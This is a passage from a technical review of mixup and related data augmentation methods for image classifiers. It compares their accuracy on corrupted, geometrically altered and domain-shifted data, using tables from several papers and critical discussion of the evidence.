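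The effect can also be small. With ten classes and a hidden layer of 1,024 units, the solution in the theorem still lets each class vary in 1,015 of the 1,024 directions. Verma and colleagues write that most directions would be empty in larger hidden layers, but their formula implies that most would not be.

### Flattening in trained networks

To test whether flattening happens in practice, Verma and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST's handwritten digits and computed the singular values of each class's representations at the first hidden layer. Singular values measure how far the representations extend along a set of perpendicular directions. The sum of all but the largest was 78.67 for ordinary training, 66.89 for input mixup and 40.98 for manifold mixup. Dropout and weight decay, two older ways to limit overfitting, gave 77.47 and 73.36.

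Part of this drop may reflect a change of scale. A network that halved all its hidden values would halve every singular value without flattening anything. The largest singular value also fell, from 51.73 to 31.65, and the ratio of the sum to the largest value fell only from 1.52 to 1.29. A separate experiment with a hidden layer of 30 units gives clearer evidence of flattening. The largest value was nearly the same for ordinary training (14.68) and manifold mixup (14.43), while most of the others were much smaller with manifold mixup. The flattening appeared only within classes. When the team analysed all ten classes together, the singular values did not clearly differ between the methods.

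These networks mixed at one fixed hidden layer, as the theorem assumes, whereas the usual algorithm picks a layer at random. The experiment also used only ordinary MNIST digits. Neither the theorem nor these measurements establish where the early layers will map a shifted input. The network has learned to be unsure about representations between the flattened classes, but if a shifted input lands on one of those classes, the network will be confident whether or not it is right.

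### Which layers matter

Averaging representations does not by itself flatten them, meaning reduce the number of directions in which they vary. *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (2026), a paper on reasoning in language models, proves that a related form of mixup, which averages fixed vectors, shrinks their spread but leaves the number of directions unchanged. So if manifold mixup flattens the representations of each class, the layers before the mixing point must have learned to produce flatter ones.

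Verma and colleagues tested how much this learning matters by blocking the updates to those earlier layers. The 18-layer ResNet then had an error of 4.33% on CIFAR-10, compared with 4.83% for ordinary training, 3.82% for input mixup and 2.95% for full manifold mixup. Most of the benefit therefore seems to depend on training the layers before the mixing point. However, blocking also gives the early layers fewer updates, and the blocked network had the highest training loss of the versions compared. Some of its extra error may therefore come from undertrained early layers rather than from the lack of flattening.

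Test accuracy also depends heavily on which layers are eligible for mixing. The table shows this accuracy in per cent for the same architecture after longer training. Block 1 means mixing at the output of the network's first block of layers, and so on.

| Eligible layers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 95.27 | 76.40 |
| Input only (input mixup) | 96.73 | 78.15 |
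| Block 1 only | 96.10 | 78.72 |
| Block 2 only | 95.19 | 76.50 |
| Blocks 1, 2 and 3 | 96.51 | 79.31 |
| Input and block 1 | 96.94 | 78.93 |
| Input and blocks 1 and 2 | 97.23 | 79.60 |
| Input and blocks 1, 2 and 3 | 96.92 | 80.18 |

On CIFAR-10, every set of layers that included the input did better than every set that left it out. The best versions of manifold mixup therefore mix both inputs and hidden representations. Mixing only after block 2 was no better than ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and hardly better on CIFAR-100.

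That result fits poorly with the idea that flattening causes the gain in accuracy. In the MNIST experiments, flattening was stronger when mixing happened later in the network, but on the CIFAR datasets, mixing only in later layers barely improved accuracy. The architectures and datasets differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Mixing hidden representations would add little if input mixup already made the hidden layers behave linearly. Chaudhry, Jayasumana and colleagues (2022), in *When does mixup promote local linearity in learned representations?*, tested this by comparing the representation of a mixed image with the mix of the two images' representations. Input mixup made the first and last layers of a wide ResNet more linear than ERM did, but made several layers in between less linear. Fisher and colleagues reached a different view after tracing mixed images through a vision transformer,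 another type of image network, whose earlier layers showed a pattern like that of manifold mixup. They plotted only two pairs of images, though, so the measurements by Chaudhry and colleagues are stronger evidence. If the middle layers do become less linear under input mixup, manifold mixup adds a constraint that input mixup lacks.

### Slopes with respect to hidden features

The explanation of input mixup as a penalty on slopes also applies to hidden layers. In *Noisy Feature Mixup*, Lim, Erichson and colleagues (2021) studied a method that adds random noise to the mixed representations. Manifold mixup is the special case with zero noise. They show that, for small mixing steps, the loss is approximately the ordinary loss plus penalties on the first and second derivatives of the output with respect to the hidden representation, averaged over the eligible layers. In the two-class case, the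 penalty on squared slopes has the same form as R₂ in the previous section, with g_k(xⱼ) − g_k(xᵢ) in place of xⱼ − xᵢ.

The slope can be gentle with respect to the hidden representation but steep with respect to the image, because the early layers may magnify small changes. This problem appears in a second theorem by Lim and colleagues, which bounds the loss under small adversarial attacks. The size of the attacks it covers is proportional to the slope with respect to the hidden representation divided by the slope with respect to the input, so the more the early layers magnify a change, the smaller the attacks it covers. The theorem also assumes that the network classifies every training example correctly, that its output has no curvature at those examples and that the hidden representations average to zero.

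In more recent theoretical work, El-Laham and colleagues treat each hidden representation as a probability distribution. Their method, M-ProbMix, uses a network that turns an input into a Gaussian (a bell curve) over possible representations and learns the curve's width. To combine two curves, they raise one to the power λ and the other to the power 1 − λ, multiply them and rescale the result. If the curves are equally wide, the new curve is centred on the ordinary weighted average, so manifold mixup is a special case. If the widths differ, the narrower curve, which represents less uncertainty, has more influence.

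They also tested these methods under a simple covariate shift. Small networks learned the curve y = x³ from 100 noisy points with x between −4 and 4, then made predictions for x between 4 and 6. Over ten runs, manifold mixup was about as good as ERM on average, both in squared error and in the probability it gave to the true values, but its results varied much more from run to run. Input mixup had a lower squared error than ERM but gave the true values much lower probability. M-ProbMix did best on both measures. Mixing hidden representations did not by itself help the networks extrapolate.

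### Mixing in a separately trained space

VarMixup takes its representation from a separate model instead of the classifier. In *On the benefits of defining vicinal distributions in latent space*, Mangla, Singh and colleagues (2021) first trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. They then averaged the codes of two training images, decoded the average into a new image and gave it the mixed label. They trained the classifier on these new images, which could not change the codes, so any benefit must come from the images and not from flattening.

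The table shows the accuracy of a 34-layer ResNet on corrupted and clean images, in per cent.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100-C | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.29 | 94.5 | 47.3 | 64.5 |
| Input mixup | 74.74 | 95.5 | 52.13 | 76.8 |
| Input mixup on rebuilt images | 74.27 | 89.88 | 43.54 | 62.24 |
| Manifold mixup | 72.54 | 95.2 | 41.42 | 75.3 |
| VarMixup | 82.57 | 93.91 | 52.57 | 73.2 |
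| Input mixup and VarMixup, chosen at random | 83.36 | 94.1 | 54.36 | 75.3 |

VarMixup was nearly 8 points more accurate than input mixup on CIFAR-10-C. Networks trained on pixel mixtures of images rebuilt by VarMixup's autoencoder did no better than ordinary input mixup, so the gain came from averaging the codes and not merely from the autoencoder's imperfect copies. On CIFAR-100-C, VarMixup led input mixup by 0.4 points, about the size of the standard deviation between runs. It was less accurate than input mixup on clean images, by 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.6 on CIFAR-100.

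Manifold mixup's low score on CIFAR-100-C may not be typical. Hu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found the opposite order in *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, where an 18-layer ResNet scored 53.3% with manifold mixup and 49.4% without mixup.

When Mangla and colleagues compared image statistics, VarMixup's images differed more from the training images than input mixup's did. They suggest that this extra variety is a main reason for VarMixup's robustness. They had expected the autoencoder's codes to suit averaging better than pixels do, because the codes should lie in a more linear space. If variety explains the robustness, the gain doesn't depend on mixed images looking realistic, which was the original argument for averaging representations instead of pixels.

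## Do these methods keep accuracy on corrupted and altered images?

Input mixup and manifold mixup both make image classifiers somewhat more accurate on corrupted images. Hu and colleagues compared the two on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, which are the CIFAR test sets with 15 kinds of corruption added. They trained every network for 200 epochs, with α = 1 for input mixup and α = 2 for manifold mixup, as in the original papers. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over all corruptions and severities.

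| Training | 18-layer ResNet, CIFAR-10-C | 18-layer ResNet, CIFAR-100-C | 28-layer wide ResNet, CIFAR-10-C | 28-layer wide ResNet, CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mixup | 75.45 | 49.40 | 74.37 | 44.51 |
| Input mixup | 79.25 | 53.29 | 77.96 | 48.72 |
| Manifold mixup | 78.71 | 53.31 | 75.38 | 48.84 |

Each number comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little. When Hu and colleagues reran input mixup on the 18-layer ResNet for another experiment, with the same settings and random seed but on different hardware, accuracy on CIFAR-100-C was 52.8% instead of 53.3%. By that standard, input mixup and manifold mixup tie on CIFAR-100-C. Input mixup did better on CIFAR-10-C, though the gap is clear only for the wide ResNet.

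Several research groups have found that input mixup improves accuracy on corrupted images. *AUGMIX* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) tested it on four architectures, and *RegMixup* (Pinto, Yang and colleagues, 2022) tested it on two. Together with the two networks above and the 34-layer ResNet that Mangla and colleagues used, these give nine comparisons with ordinary training. Input mixup was more accurate in all nine on both test sets, by 3.5 to 6.2 points on CIFAR-10-C and by 2.0 to 4.8 points on CIFAR-100-C.

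Manifold mixup appears in three of the nine comparisons, and its results are less consistent. On CIFAR-10-C it beat ordinary training by 1.0 to 3.3 points but did worse than input mixup every time. On CIFAR-100-C it matched input mixup in the two comparisons by Hu and colleagues, but Mangla and colleagues found it almost 11 points worse.

Better accuracy on clean images explains little of input mixup's gain on corrupted ones. Averaged over the four architectures that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, mixup reduced error from 29.0% to 23.5% on CIFAR-10-C, but only from 5.4% to 5.2% on clean CIFAR-10. With input mixup, the wide ResNet of Hu and colleagues was slightly less accurate on clean images (94.7% against 94.9%) but 3.6 points more accurate on corrupted ones. Most of the accuracy loss from corruption remains, however. In Hu and colleagues' 18-layer ResNet, corruption lowered CIFAR-10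 accuracy by 19 points without mixup and by 16 points with it.

Mixup also makes predictions a little steadier. Hendrycks and colleagues used short videos in which an image changes gradually, for example by getting brighter, and counted how often the predicted class changed from one frame to the next. The average rate was 4.3% with ordinary training and 3.6% with mixup.

Stronger mixing seems to help more on corrupted images than on clean ones. When Hu and colleagues raised α from 0.2 to 1 in the 18-layer ResNet, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose from 77.0% to 79.2%, while accuracy on clean images stayed between 95.6% and 95.8%. Accuracy on clean validation images would therefore have been of little use for choosing α. On CIFAR-100-C, accuracy did not rise steadily with α, and stronger mixing usually came with worse calibration.

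The same team also tried both methods with an explicit penalty on the slope of the loss. The penalty changed accuracy on corrupted images by at most 1.5 points in the 18-layer ResNet. Either mixing already provides most of the useful smoothness, or this smoothness matters less for corruptions than the theory that mixup acts as a slope penalty suggests.

### A problem with the severity levels

The five severities in CIFAR-10-C are not comparable steps, although averaging over them treats them as if they were. Hu and colleagues point out that accuracy at the same severity can differ by more than 40 points between types of corruption. At severity 1, most ordinary networks already score around 95%, which leaves almost no room for improvement on a fifth of the benchmark. A method's average gain therefore understates its gain on the hard images.

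Their corrected version adjusts the intensity of each corruption until an ordinary ResNet reaches a target accuracy. From severity 1 to severity 5, the targets fall from about 85% to 50% for CIFAR-10, and from 60% to 20% in steps of ten points for CIFAR-100. An 18-layer ResNet scored 86%, 79%, 70%, 62% and 52% on the five new CIFAR-10 levels.

The levels fit other networks less well. At severity 5, a 50-layer ResNet scored 57% on low-contrast images but only 40% on those with defocus blur. Another drawback is that the new levels measure how badly the damage affects one family of networks, while the original levels were meant to reflect how people perceive it. Hu and colleagues tested only ordinary ResNets on the corrected sets, so it is unclear whether the ranking of the mixup methods would change.

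### Which corruptions benefit

*Beyond Dark Knowledge* (Medina, Honeine and colleagues, 2026) reports results for each corruption, but its method combines mixup with knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to reproduce the predictions of a larger "teacher". The student was a MobileNetV2, which learned from its teacher's predictions on mixed CIFAR-100 images. The teachers started from ImageNet weights, and the team fine-tuned them on CIFAR-100 without mixup.

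The table shows accuracy for the student with the strongest teacher, the ConvNeXt-Large network, and for a baseline student without a teacher. The averages over severities are calculated from the published results.

| Corruption | Baseline, average | Distilled, average | Baseline, severity 5 | Distilled, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low contrast | 60.75 | 79.83 | 26.87 | 65.88 |
| Motion blur | 60.09 | 71.08 | 47.07 | 60.41 |
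| Fog | 69.02 | 79.92 | 46.90 | 64.85 |
| Gaussian noise | 15.39 | 22.23 | 6.06 | 9.27 |
| JPEG compression | 52.06 | 56.27 | 42.07 | 45.57 |
| Pixelation | 52.89 | 54.39 | 19.45 | 18.05 |

The distilled student was also about 5 points better than the baseline on clean images. Its gain was much larger under contrast changes, motion blur and fog, and smaller under JPEG compression and pixelation. Under heavy pixelation, it fell below the baseline.

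Medina and colleagues argue that mixup helps most with corruptions that resemble blended images. Lowering contrast amounts to averaging an image with plain grey, and fog similarly lays a pale pattern over the picture. But Gaussian noise adds a fine grain that no blend of two photographs would contain, and severe pixelation destroys the overall shapes that blending preserves.

The explanation came after the results, and it doesn't fit all of them well. Pixelation replaces each block of pixels with a single colour, which is also a kind of averaging, yet it is the only corruption where the method fails. The pixelation results probably contain a copying error, since the students of two teachers have identical accuracy at four severities. But the students of the other two teachers also fell below the baseline, so the failure is probably real.

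It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from mixup. Medina and colleagues describe the baseline student as trained with mixup alone in one place and without mixup in another. If the first description is right, the table measures the benefit of having a teacher. They give no corruption results for a student distilled without mixup, which would have helped separate the effects of mixup and the teacher. The results for their weakest teacher, ConvNeXt-Tiny, do rule out general accuracy as the cause. Its student matched the baseline on clean images (81.1%), but was about 3 points better on average over the corruptions and scored 51% against the baseline's 27% at the lowest contrast.

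One of the teachers was a pretrained vision transformer, an architecture that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Its student gained about 8 points on average over the six corruptions, nearly as much as the student of ConvNeXt-Large. But the team did not use mixup when fine-tuning the transformer, so this result does not show how mixup affects transformers. The students and all the other networks trained on mixed images in this section are convolutional, and Hu and colleagues explicitly exclude transformers from their study.

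### AugMix, CutMix and NoisyMix

AugMix is a much stronger defence against corruptions than mixup. It also averages images, but every image in the average is a version of the same original, so the label doesn't change. For each training image, it works as follows:

1. Build three altered copies. Each goes through a chain of one to three random operations, such as rotating the image, shearing it or reducing its number of colours.
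2. Average the three copies with random weights.
3. Average the result with the original image, using a weight drawn from a Beta(1, 1) distribution.
4. Repeat the first three steps to get a second version.
5. Train the network to classify the original correctly and to make similar predictions for all three images.

The last step uses a consistency loss called the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the predicted probabilities for the three images and M is their average, the loss is

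JS = (1/3) (KL[p₁ ‖ M] + KL[p₂ ‖ M] + KL[p₃ ‖ M]),

where KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The loss is zero only if all three predictions agree.

Across four architectures, AugMix had an average error of 12.5% on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 23.5% for mixup and 29.0% for ordinary training. On CIFAR-100-C, the average errors were 38.3%, 52.6% and 55.6%, respectively. AugMix also reduced a ResNet-50's mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 80.6 to 68.4. Hendrycks and colleagues did not include mixup in the ImageNet-C comparison.

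In their tests on a wide ResNet, ordinary training had an error of 26.9% on CIFAR-10-C. Applying one random chain of operations to each image reduced it to 17.0%, and averaging several chains reduced it to 13.1%. Adding the consistency loss, which completes AugMix, reduced it to 11.2%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the variety of the altered images. Mangla and colleagues similarly suggest that variety explains the robustness of VarMixup, their method of mixing the codes an autoencoder produces from images.

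Combining AugMix with mixup raised the error to 13.3%. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the extra mixing may cause more manifold intrusion, in which a mixed image resembles a real one with a different label. They did not test this explanation.

CutMix pastes a patch from one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion to the area. Like mixup, it blends labels, but it doesn't blend pixels. In a wide ResNet, Pinto and colleagues found that CutMix raised accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 from 96.1% to 96.7% but lowered it from 76.6% to 71.4% on CIFAR-10-C and from 52.5% to 46.6% on CIFAR-100-C. Hendrycks and colleagues found a loss of only about one point on CIFAR-10-C and no loss on CIFAR-100-C. Neither team found a gain comparable to mixup's, so blending labels alone probably doesn't protect against corruptions. Blending pixels seems to matter, as one would expect if mixup helps most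 with corruptions that look like blends.

NoisyMix combines all of these ingredients except CutMix. Erichson, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *NoisyMix*, start from manifold mixup and add random noise to the mixed representation, which becomes

h̃ = (1 + σ₁ξ₁) ⊙ (λg_k(x) + (1 − λ)g_k(x′)) + σ₂ξ₂.

Here ξ₁ and ξ₂ are random noise, σ₁ and σ₂ set its strength, and ⊙ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry. A consistency loss compares the network's prediction for a mix of two images with its prediction for the same mix of their AugMix versions. The total loss is the classification loss on the noisy mixes plus a fixed weight γ times this consistency loss.

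In the comparison by Hu and colleagues, an 18-layer ResNet trained with NoisyMix scored about 91.5% on CIFAR-10-C and 71.6% on CIFAR-100-C, compared with 78.7% and 53.3% for manifold mixup. NoisyMix also trains on AugMix's altered images, so this lead can't be credited only to mixing and noise. AugMix alone reached 90.0% and 68.2% in the larger wide ResNet used by Pinto and colleagues.

Mixing and noise may still help. Erichson and colleagues report that NoisyMix beats AugMix by more than 4 points on both ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, with a similar amount of computation for training. By contrast, the attempt to stack AugMix on mixup failed. One difference is that NoisyMix applies mixed labels only to mixes of the original images and uses the altered versions only in the consistency loss, which needs no labels. That might avoid some conflicts between labels, though the results don't isolate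 its effect.

### Rotated, sheared and rescaled images

Manifold mixup's best results under shift are on geometrically altered images, in the paper that introduced it. Verma and colleagues trained 34-layer ResNets on ordinary CIFAR-100 images and tested them on rotated, sheared or rescaled ones. These alterations don't change the correct labels, so this is covariate shift in the strict sense. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

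| Change to the test images | Manifold mixup (α = 2) | Input mixup (α = 2) | Input mixup (α = 1) | No mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation up to 20° | 60.08 | 56.48 | 55.55 | 52.96 |
| Rotation up to 40° | 42.13 | 36.78 | 37.73 | 33.82 |
| Shearing up to 28.6° | 62.85 | 60.01 | 58.16 | 55.92 |
| Shearing up to 57.3° | 44.27 | 39.70 | 39.34 | 35.66 |
| Zoom in, mild (80%) | 52.70 | 50.47 | 52.18 | 47.95 |
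| Zoom in, strong (60%) | 11.49 | 13.12 | 13.75 | 12.68 |
| Zoom out, mild (120%) | 63.59 | 61.62 | 60.02 | 43.18 |
| Zoom out, strong (140%) | 45.29 | 42.02 | 41.81 | 19.34 |

Manifold mixup did best on seven of the eight tests, partly because it produced a better classifier overall. On unaltered CIFAR-100 images, the same architecture scored 76.5% without mixup, 79.5% with input mixup and 81.7% with manifold mixup. The 5-point gain from no mixup to manifold mixup could account for more than half of the 7 to 9 points that manifold mixup gained on rotation and shearing.

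It cannot account for the results on zoomed-out images, where manifold mixup gained 20 and 26 points over ordinary training. Input mixup achieved most of that gain too, so most of it did not depend on mixing hidden representations. Verma and colleagues attribute the results to better representations but don't explain why the gain should be so much larger for zooming out than for the other changes.

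At the strongest zoom in, manifold mixup had an accuracy of 11.49%, below the 12.68% of ordinary training. The published table gives no spread between runs, so the difference may be due to chance. All the methods did very badly on these images, and there is no sign that either kind of mixup helped much.

These results are more favourable to manifold mixup than those on corrupted images, where it was no better than input mixup. The type of shift may be the reason, since corruptions mostly change pixel values while rotation and shearing change shapes. But Verma and colleagues also trained their main CIFAR networks for 1,200 epochs, six times as long as Hu and colleagues did, and their manifold mixup networks had a larger lead on clean images too. Testing both kinds of shift on the same networks would help show whether the type of shift is the reason.

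### New photographs and artwork

Corruptions and deformations are changes that software makes to existing test images. Pinto and colleagues also tested mixup on new photographs and artwork. Their own method, RegMixup, adds the ordinary loss on unmixed images to the mixup loss. The first table gives the percentage accuracy of a 28-layer wide ResNet, averaged over five runs. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 are the two attempts to recreate the CIFAR-10 test set. The ensemble averages the predictions of five ordinary networks.

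| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10.2 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (ERM) | 96.14 | 76.60 | 90.73 | 84.79 | 81.58 | 52.54 |
| Mixup | 97.01 | 81.68 | 91.29 | 86.55 | 82.60 | 56.99 |
| RegMixup | 97.46 | 83.13 | 92.79 | 88.05 | 83.25 | 59.44 |
| AugMix | 96.40 | 90.02 | 91.6 | 85.9 | 81.10 | 68.15 |
| Ensemble of five | 96.75 | 78.32 | 92.17 | 85.59 | 83.85 | 55.58 |

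The second table gives the results for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (ERM) | 76.60 | 64.53 | 36.41 | 24.72 | 2.76 |
| Mixup | 77.15 | 64.58 | 39.05 | 26.34 | 3.29 |
| RegMixup | 77.68 | 65.66 | 39.76 | 26.98 | 5.96 |
| AugMix | 76.88 | 64.94 | 38.29 | 25.61 | 2.63 |
| Ensemble of five | 78.22 | 66.68 | 38.94 | 27.03 | 2.11 |

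Mixup raised accuracy by 5.1 points on CIFAR-10-C but by only 0.6 on CIFAR-10.1, less than its gain on the original test set. CIFAR-10.1 has 2,000 images, so 0.6 points is about 11 of them. A ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 gained more, 1.5 points. On ImageNet-V2, the recreated ImageNet test set, mixup gained 0.05 points. It gained more on artwork, with 2.6 points on ImageNet-R and 1.6 on ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 0.6 on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Mixup therefore seems to help more when the images look very different than when they are new and slightly harder photographs.

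Even the better results leave most of the problem unsolved. A ResNet-50 trained with mixup still misclassified 61% of the renditions in ImageNet-R and 74% of the sketches. On ImageNet-A, RegMixup reached 6% accuracy, about twice that of ordinary training. Scores on ImageNet-A are low partly because the dataset was built from images that ResNet-50 misclassified.

RegMixup beat mixup on every test set in both tables, though the comparison may be slightly unfair to mixup on corrupted images. Pinto and colleagues chose α by accuracy on held-out images from the original distribution. These were a tenth of the training set for CIFAR and a tenth of the test set for ImageNet, which they left out of the final evaluation. This rightly kept the shifted images out of the tuning, but it led them to use α = 0.3 for mixup on CIFAR-10, although α = 1 was only 0.03 points less accurate on the held-out images.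 The experiments by Hu and colleagues suggest that α = 1 would have done better on CIFAR-10-C. RegMixup's best values were much larger, between 10 and 20, so most of its mixed images were close to even blends. Its extra loss on unmixed images seems to let a network benefit from strong mixing without losing accuracy on clean images.

Training with RegMixup took about 1.5 times as long as ordinary training, and training with mixup took about 1.2 times as long. AugMix took almost four times as long, and the ensemble took five times as long.

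AugMix led by a wide margin on the corrupted images but not on the others. RegMixup beat it on CIFAR-10.1, CIFAR-10.2 and all four shifted ImageNet sets, and even plain mixup beat it on four of those six. Pinto and colleagues suspect that AugMix has an advantage on the corrupted images because its operations resemble the synthetic corruptions. Hendrycks and colleagues had tried to prevent this by removing every operation that overlaps with the benchmark, including changes of contrast and brightness. But Erichson and colleagues' list of AugMix operations includes two that adjust contrast automatically, so some resemblance remains.

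CutMix, by contrast, lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by 5 points but scored 87.1% on CIFAR-10.2, higher than both mixup and AugMix. A method's accuracy on corrupted images is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on newly collected photographs.

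## Do the gains carry over to new hospitals, cameras and recording sites?

Mixup improves accuracy on corrupted images, but this gain does not carry over reliably to data from new places. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, tested it on three tasks where the test data came from sites that were absent from training:

- iWildCam, one of the WILDS datasets, contains photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, and the task is to name the species. The training set covers 243 cameras.
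- Camelyon17 is the tumour dataset from WILDS, with three hospitals for training and another for testing.
- BirdCalls, which the team compiled, contains recordings from nine training microphones, and the task is to name the bird. The network receives each recording as a spectrogram, a picture of its pitches over time.

iWildCam and BirdCalls are scored by macro F1, and Camelyon17 by accuracy. For each species, F1 combines the share of its examples that the network correctly identifies with the share of the network's predictions of that species that are correct. Macro F1 averages these scores over all species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one.

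| Training | iWildCam, known cameras | iWildCam, new cameras | Camelyon17, known hospitals | Camelyon17, new hospital | BirdCalls, known microphones | BirdCalls, new microphones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 46.5 | 30.2 | 89.3 | 65.2 | 70.0 | 27.8 |
| Mixup | 45.5 | 28.9 | 86.9 | 69.4 | 74.0 | 26.3 |
| Best general-purpose augmentation | 48.9 | 33.3 | 94.9 | 75.3 | 71.2 | 31.8 |
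| Augmentation designed for the shift | 50.2 | 36.5 | 96.7 | 90.5 | 75.6 | 37.8 |

RandAugment, which applies random standard edits to an image, was the best general-purpose augmentation on the first two datasets. On BirdCalls, the best was a filter that removes random high or low pitches.

Mixup lowered performance by 1.3 points on new cameras, about three times the standard error of the difference, so the loss is probably real. On BirdCalls, it raised performance by 4 points on the microphones used in training but lowered it by 1.5 points on new ones.

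Mixup's 4.2-point gain at the new hospital is harder to judge. Gao and colleagues trained 20 networks per method and report standard errors of 2.6 points for ordinary training and 2.1 for mixup. With errors that large, the gain could easily be chance. But *Connect Later* (2024), a paper on fine-tuning, gives the same 65.2% for ordinary training over 20 runs, with a 95% confidence interval of only ±1.1. That interval would follow if 2.6 were the standard deviation between runs. In that case the gain would be well beyond chance, and mixup's drop in performance on BirdCalls would also be more certain. Either way, one hospital is a small sample, and all 85,054 test patches come from ten slides, according to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021).

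These experiments tested only fairly weak mixing (α = 0.2 and α = 0.4), and stronger mixing had worked better on CIFAR-10-C. LISA, a form of selective mixup, scored higher than ordinary mixup at the new sites in all three datasets.

### Randomising what varies by site

The augmentations designed for each shift did far better than mixup. For Camelyon17, the team used stain colour jitter, which randomly changes a patch's colours along the axes of the two dyes that laboratories use. For iWildCam, they pasted each animal onto a background from another camera that had photographed the same species. For BirdCalls, they pasted bird calls onto other recordings from the same region and varied the spectrogram's colours to imitate different microphone settings.

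To explain the results, Gao and colleagues divide the features of an input into four kinds, shown here for wildlife photographs.

| | Similar at every site | Varies by site |
|---|---|---|
| Helps predict the label | The animal | The habitat, such as savanna or forest |
| Does not help | The direction the animal faces | The exact trees in the background |

A network trained on few sites can't distinguish the habitat from the details of a particular camera's view. If the only savanna camera has two trees in view, those trees predict a zebra as well as the savanna does. More photographs from that camera wouldn't correct this, because they would all contain the same two trees.

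The team prove a version of this for linear regression with unlimited data from each site. The label is

y = β_obj · x_obj + β_robust · μ_d + noise,

where x_obj describes the animal and μ_d the useful attributes of site d, such as its habitat. The model sees only a noisy version of μ_d, mixed in with the site's irrelevant attributes. Let D be the number of training sites and p the number of site-dependent features, both useful and irrelevant. If D is smaller than p, the expected error at new sites exceeds the best achievable error by at least

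C (1 − D/p), with C = ‖β_robust‖² τ²γ² / (1 + γ²).

Here τ² is the variance of the attributes between sites, and γ² is the ratio of that variance to the variance within a site. C is also the excess error of a model that ignores every site-dependent feature. The team's simulations used 5 useful and 500 irrelevant features. With those features and 50 training sites, the excess error would be at least 90% of C, however many photographs each site supplied. Randomising the irrelevant features stops the model from relying on them. The bound on the excess error then shrinks roughly in proportion to (log D)/D, once there are enough sites to learn the five useful features.

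General-purpose augmentations don't help in this theory, because it assumes they change only features unrelated to both the site and the label. Mixup doesn't quite fit that assumption, since it blends the whole image, including the background, but it also blends the labels. Suppose dark stain is correlated with tumours in the training hospitals. For random pairs with a given λ, mixing multiplies the variance of the darkness, the variance of the label and their covariance by the same factor, λ² + (1 − λ)², so the correlation doesn't change. Stain jitter weakens the correlation because it changes the darkness but not the label.

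For linear regression, this agrees with Hanselle and colleagues' proof that mixup leaves the solution unchanged. A deep network isn't linear, so mixup could still change how much the network relies on the stain, but there is no particular reason to expect that reliance to fall. Gao and colleagues add that mixup may damage useful features, for example by blending the shapes of cells.

They also tested whether the pasted backgrounds need to suit the animal. Pasting animals onto backgrounds from any camera lowered macro F1 on new cameras from 36.5 to 34.7, and pasting bird calls across regions lowered macro F1 from 37.8 to 33.7, so habitat is worth preserving. Even these cruder versions beat training without augmentation, by 4.5 and 5.9 points. These gains are unexpected under the theorems for unlimited data but more consistent with the simulations with limited data, in which randomising all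 site-dependent features helped when there were few sites.

Targeted augmentation requires someone to know in advance what will change. Stain jitter would do little for a hospital whose slides differ in something other than stain. Pasting animals onto other backgrounds also requires their outlines.

In *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed a more automatic method. It uses a Fourier transform to split an image into amplitudes, which carry much of its overall style, and phases, which carry much of its structure. It then blends the amplitudes with those of an unlabelled image from the test domain and keeps the original phases and label. Starting from a pretrained network, this raised accuracy on Camelyon17's new hospital from 91.4% to 95.3% and macro F1 on new cameras from 31.2 to 34.2. Blending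 pixels instead lowered accuracy to 69.8% and macro F1 to 29.1, though it gained 2.3 points on BirdCalls. Unlike mixup, the pixel version keeps the first image's label in full, which may account for some of the decline. Still, the drop of more than 20 points on tissue images fits the suspicion that blending spoils the shapes of cells.

### Mixup under equal tuning

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine methods under identical conditions. Its test suite, DomainBed, contains seven image datasets, each with several domains. For example, Terra Incognita has wildlife photographs from four camera locations, and PACS has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The researchers held out one domain at a time, trained on the others and tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method. They repeated the whole study three times, training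 45,900 networks in total. Ordinary mixup pairs examples regardless of domain, but DomainBed's version pairs examples from different domains.

Each of the 20 combinations produces a different network, and someone has to choose one without labelled data from the new domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared two ways of choosing, plus a third that uses labelled images from the held-out domain. The third would not be possible in practice, but it gives a rough idea of how much better the choice could be. The table shows percentage accuracy on the held-out domains.

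| Data used to choose the network | ERM, all datasets | Mixup, all datasets | ERM, Terra Incognita | Mixup, Terra Incognita |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare images from the training domains | 67.0 | 67.1 | 47.2 | 48.9 |
| Each training domain in turn, left out of training | 63.8 | 63.6 | 46.2 | 46.1 |
| Images from the test domain | 68.9 | 69.0 | 52.7 | 52.9 |

Mixup's average was never more than 0.2 points from ERM's, and no other method beat ERM's average by more than one point. Some differences on individual datasets were larger. When the team used spare images from the training domains to choose networks, mixup beat ERM by 1.7 points on Terra Incognita and 1.5 on Office-Home, a set of images of everyday objects, but trailed it by 1.4 on PACS and 1.6 on DomainNet, the largest dataset.

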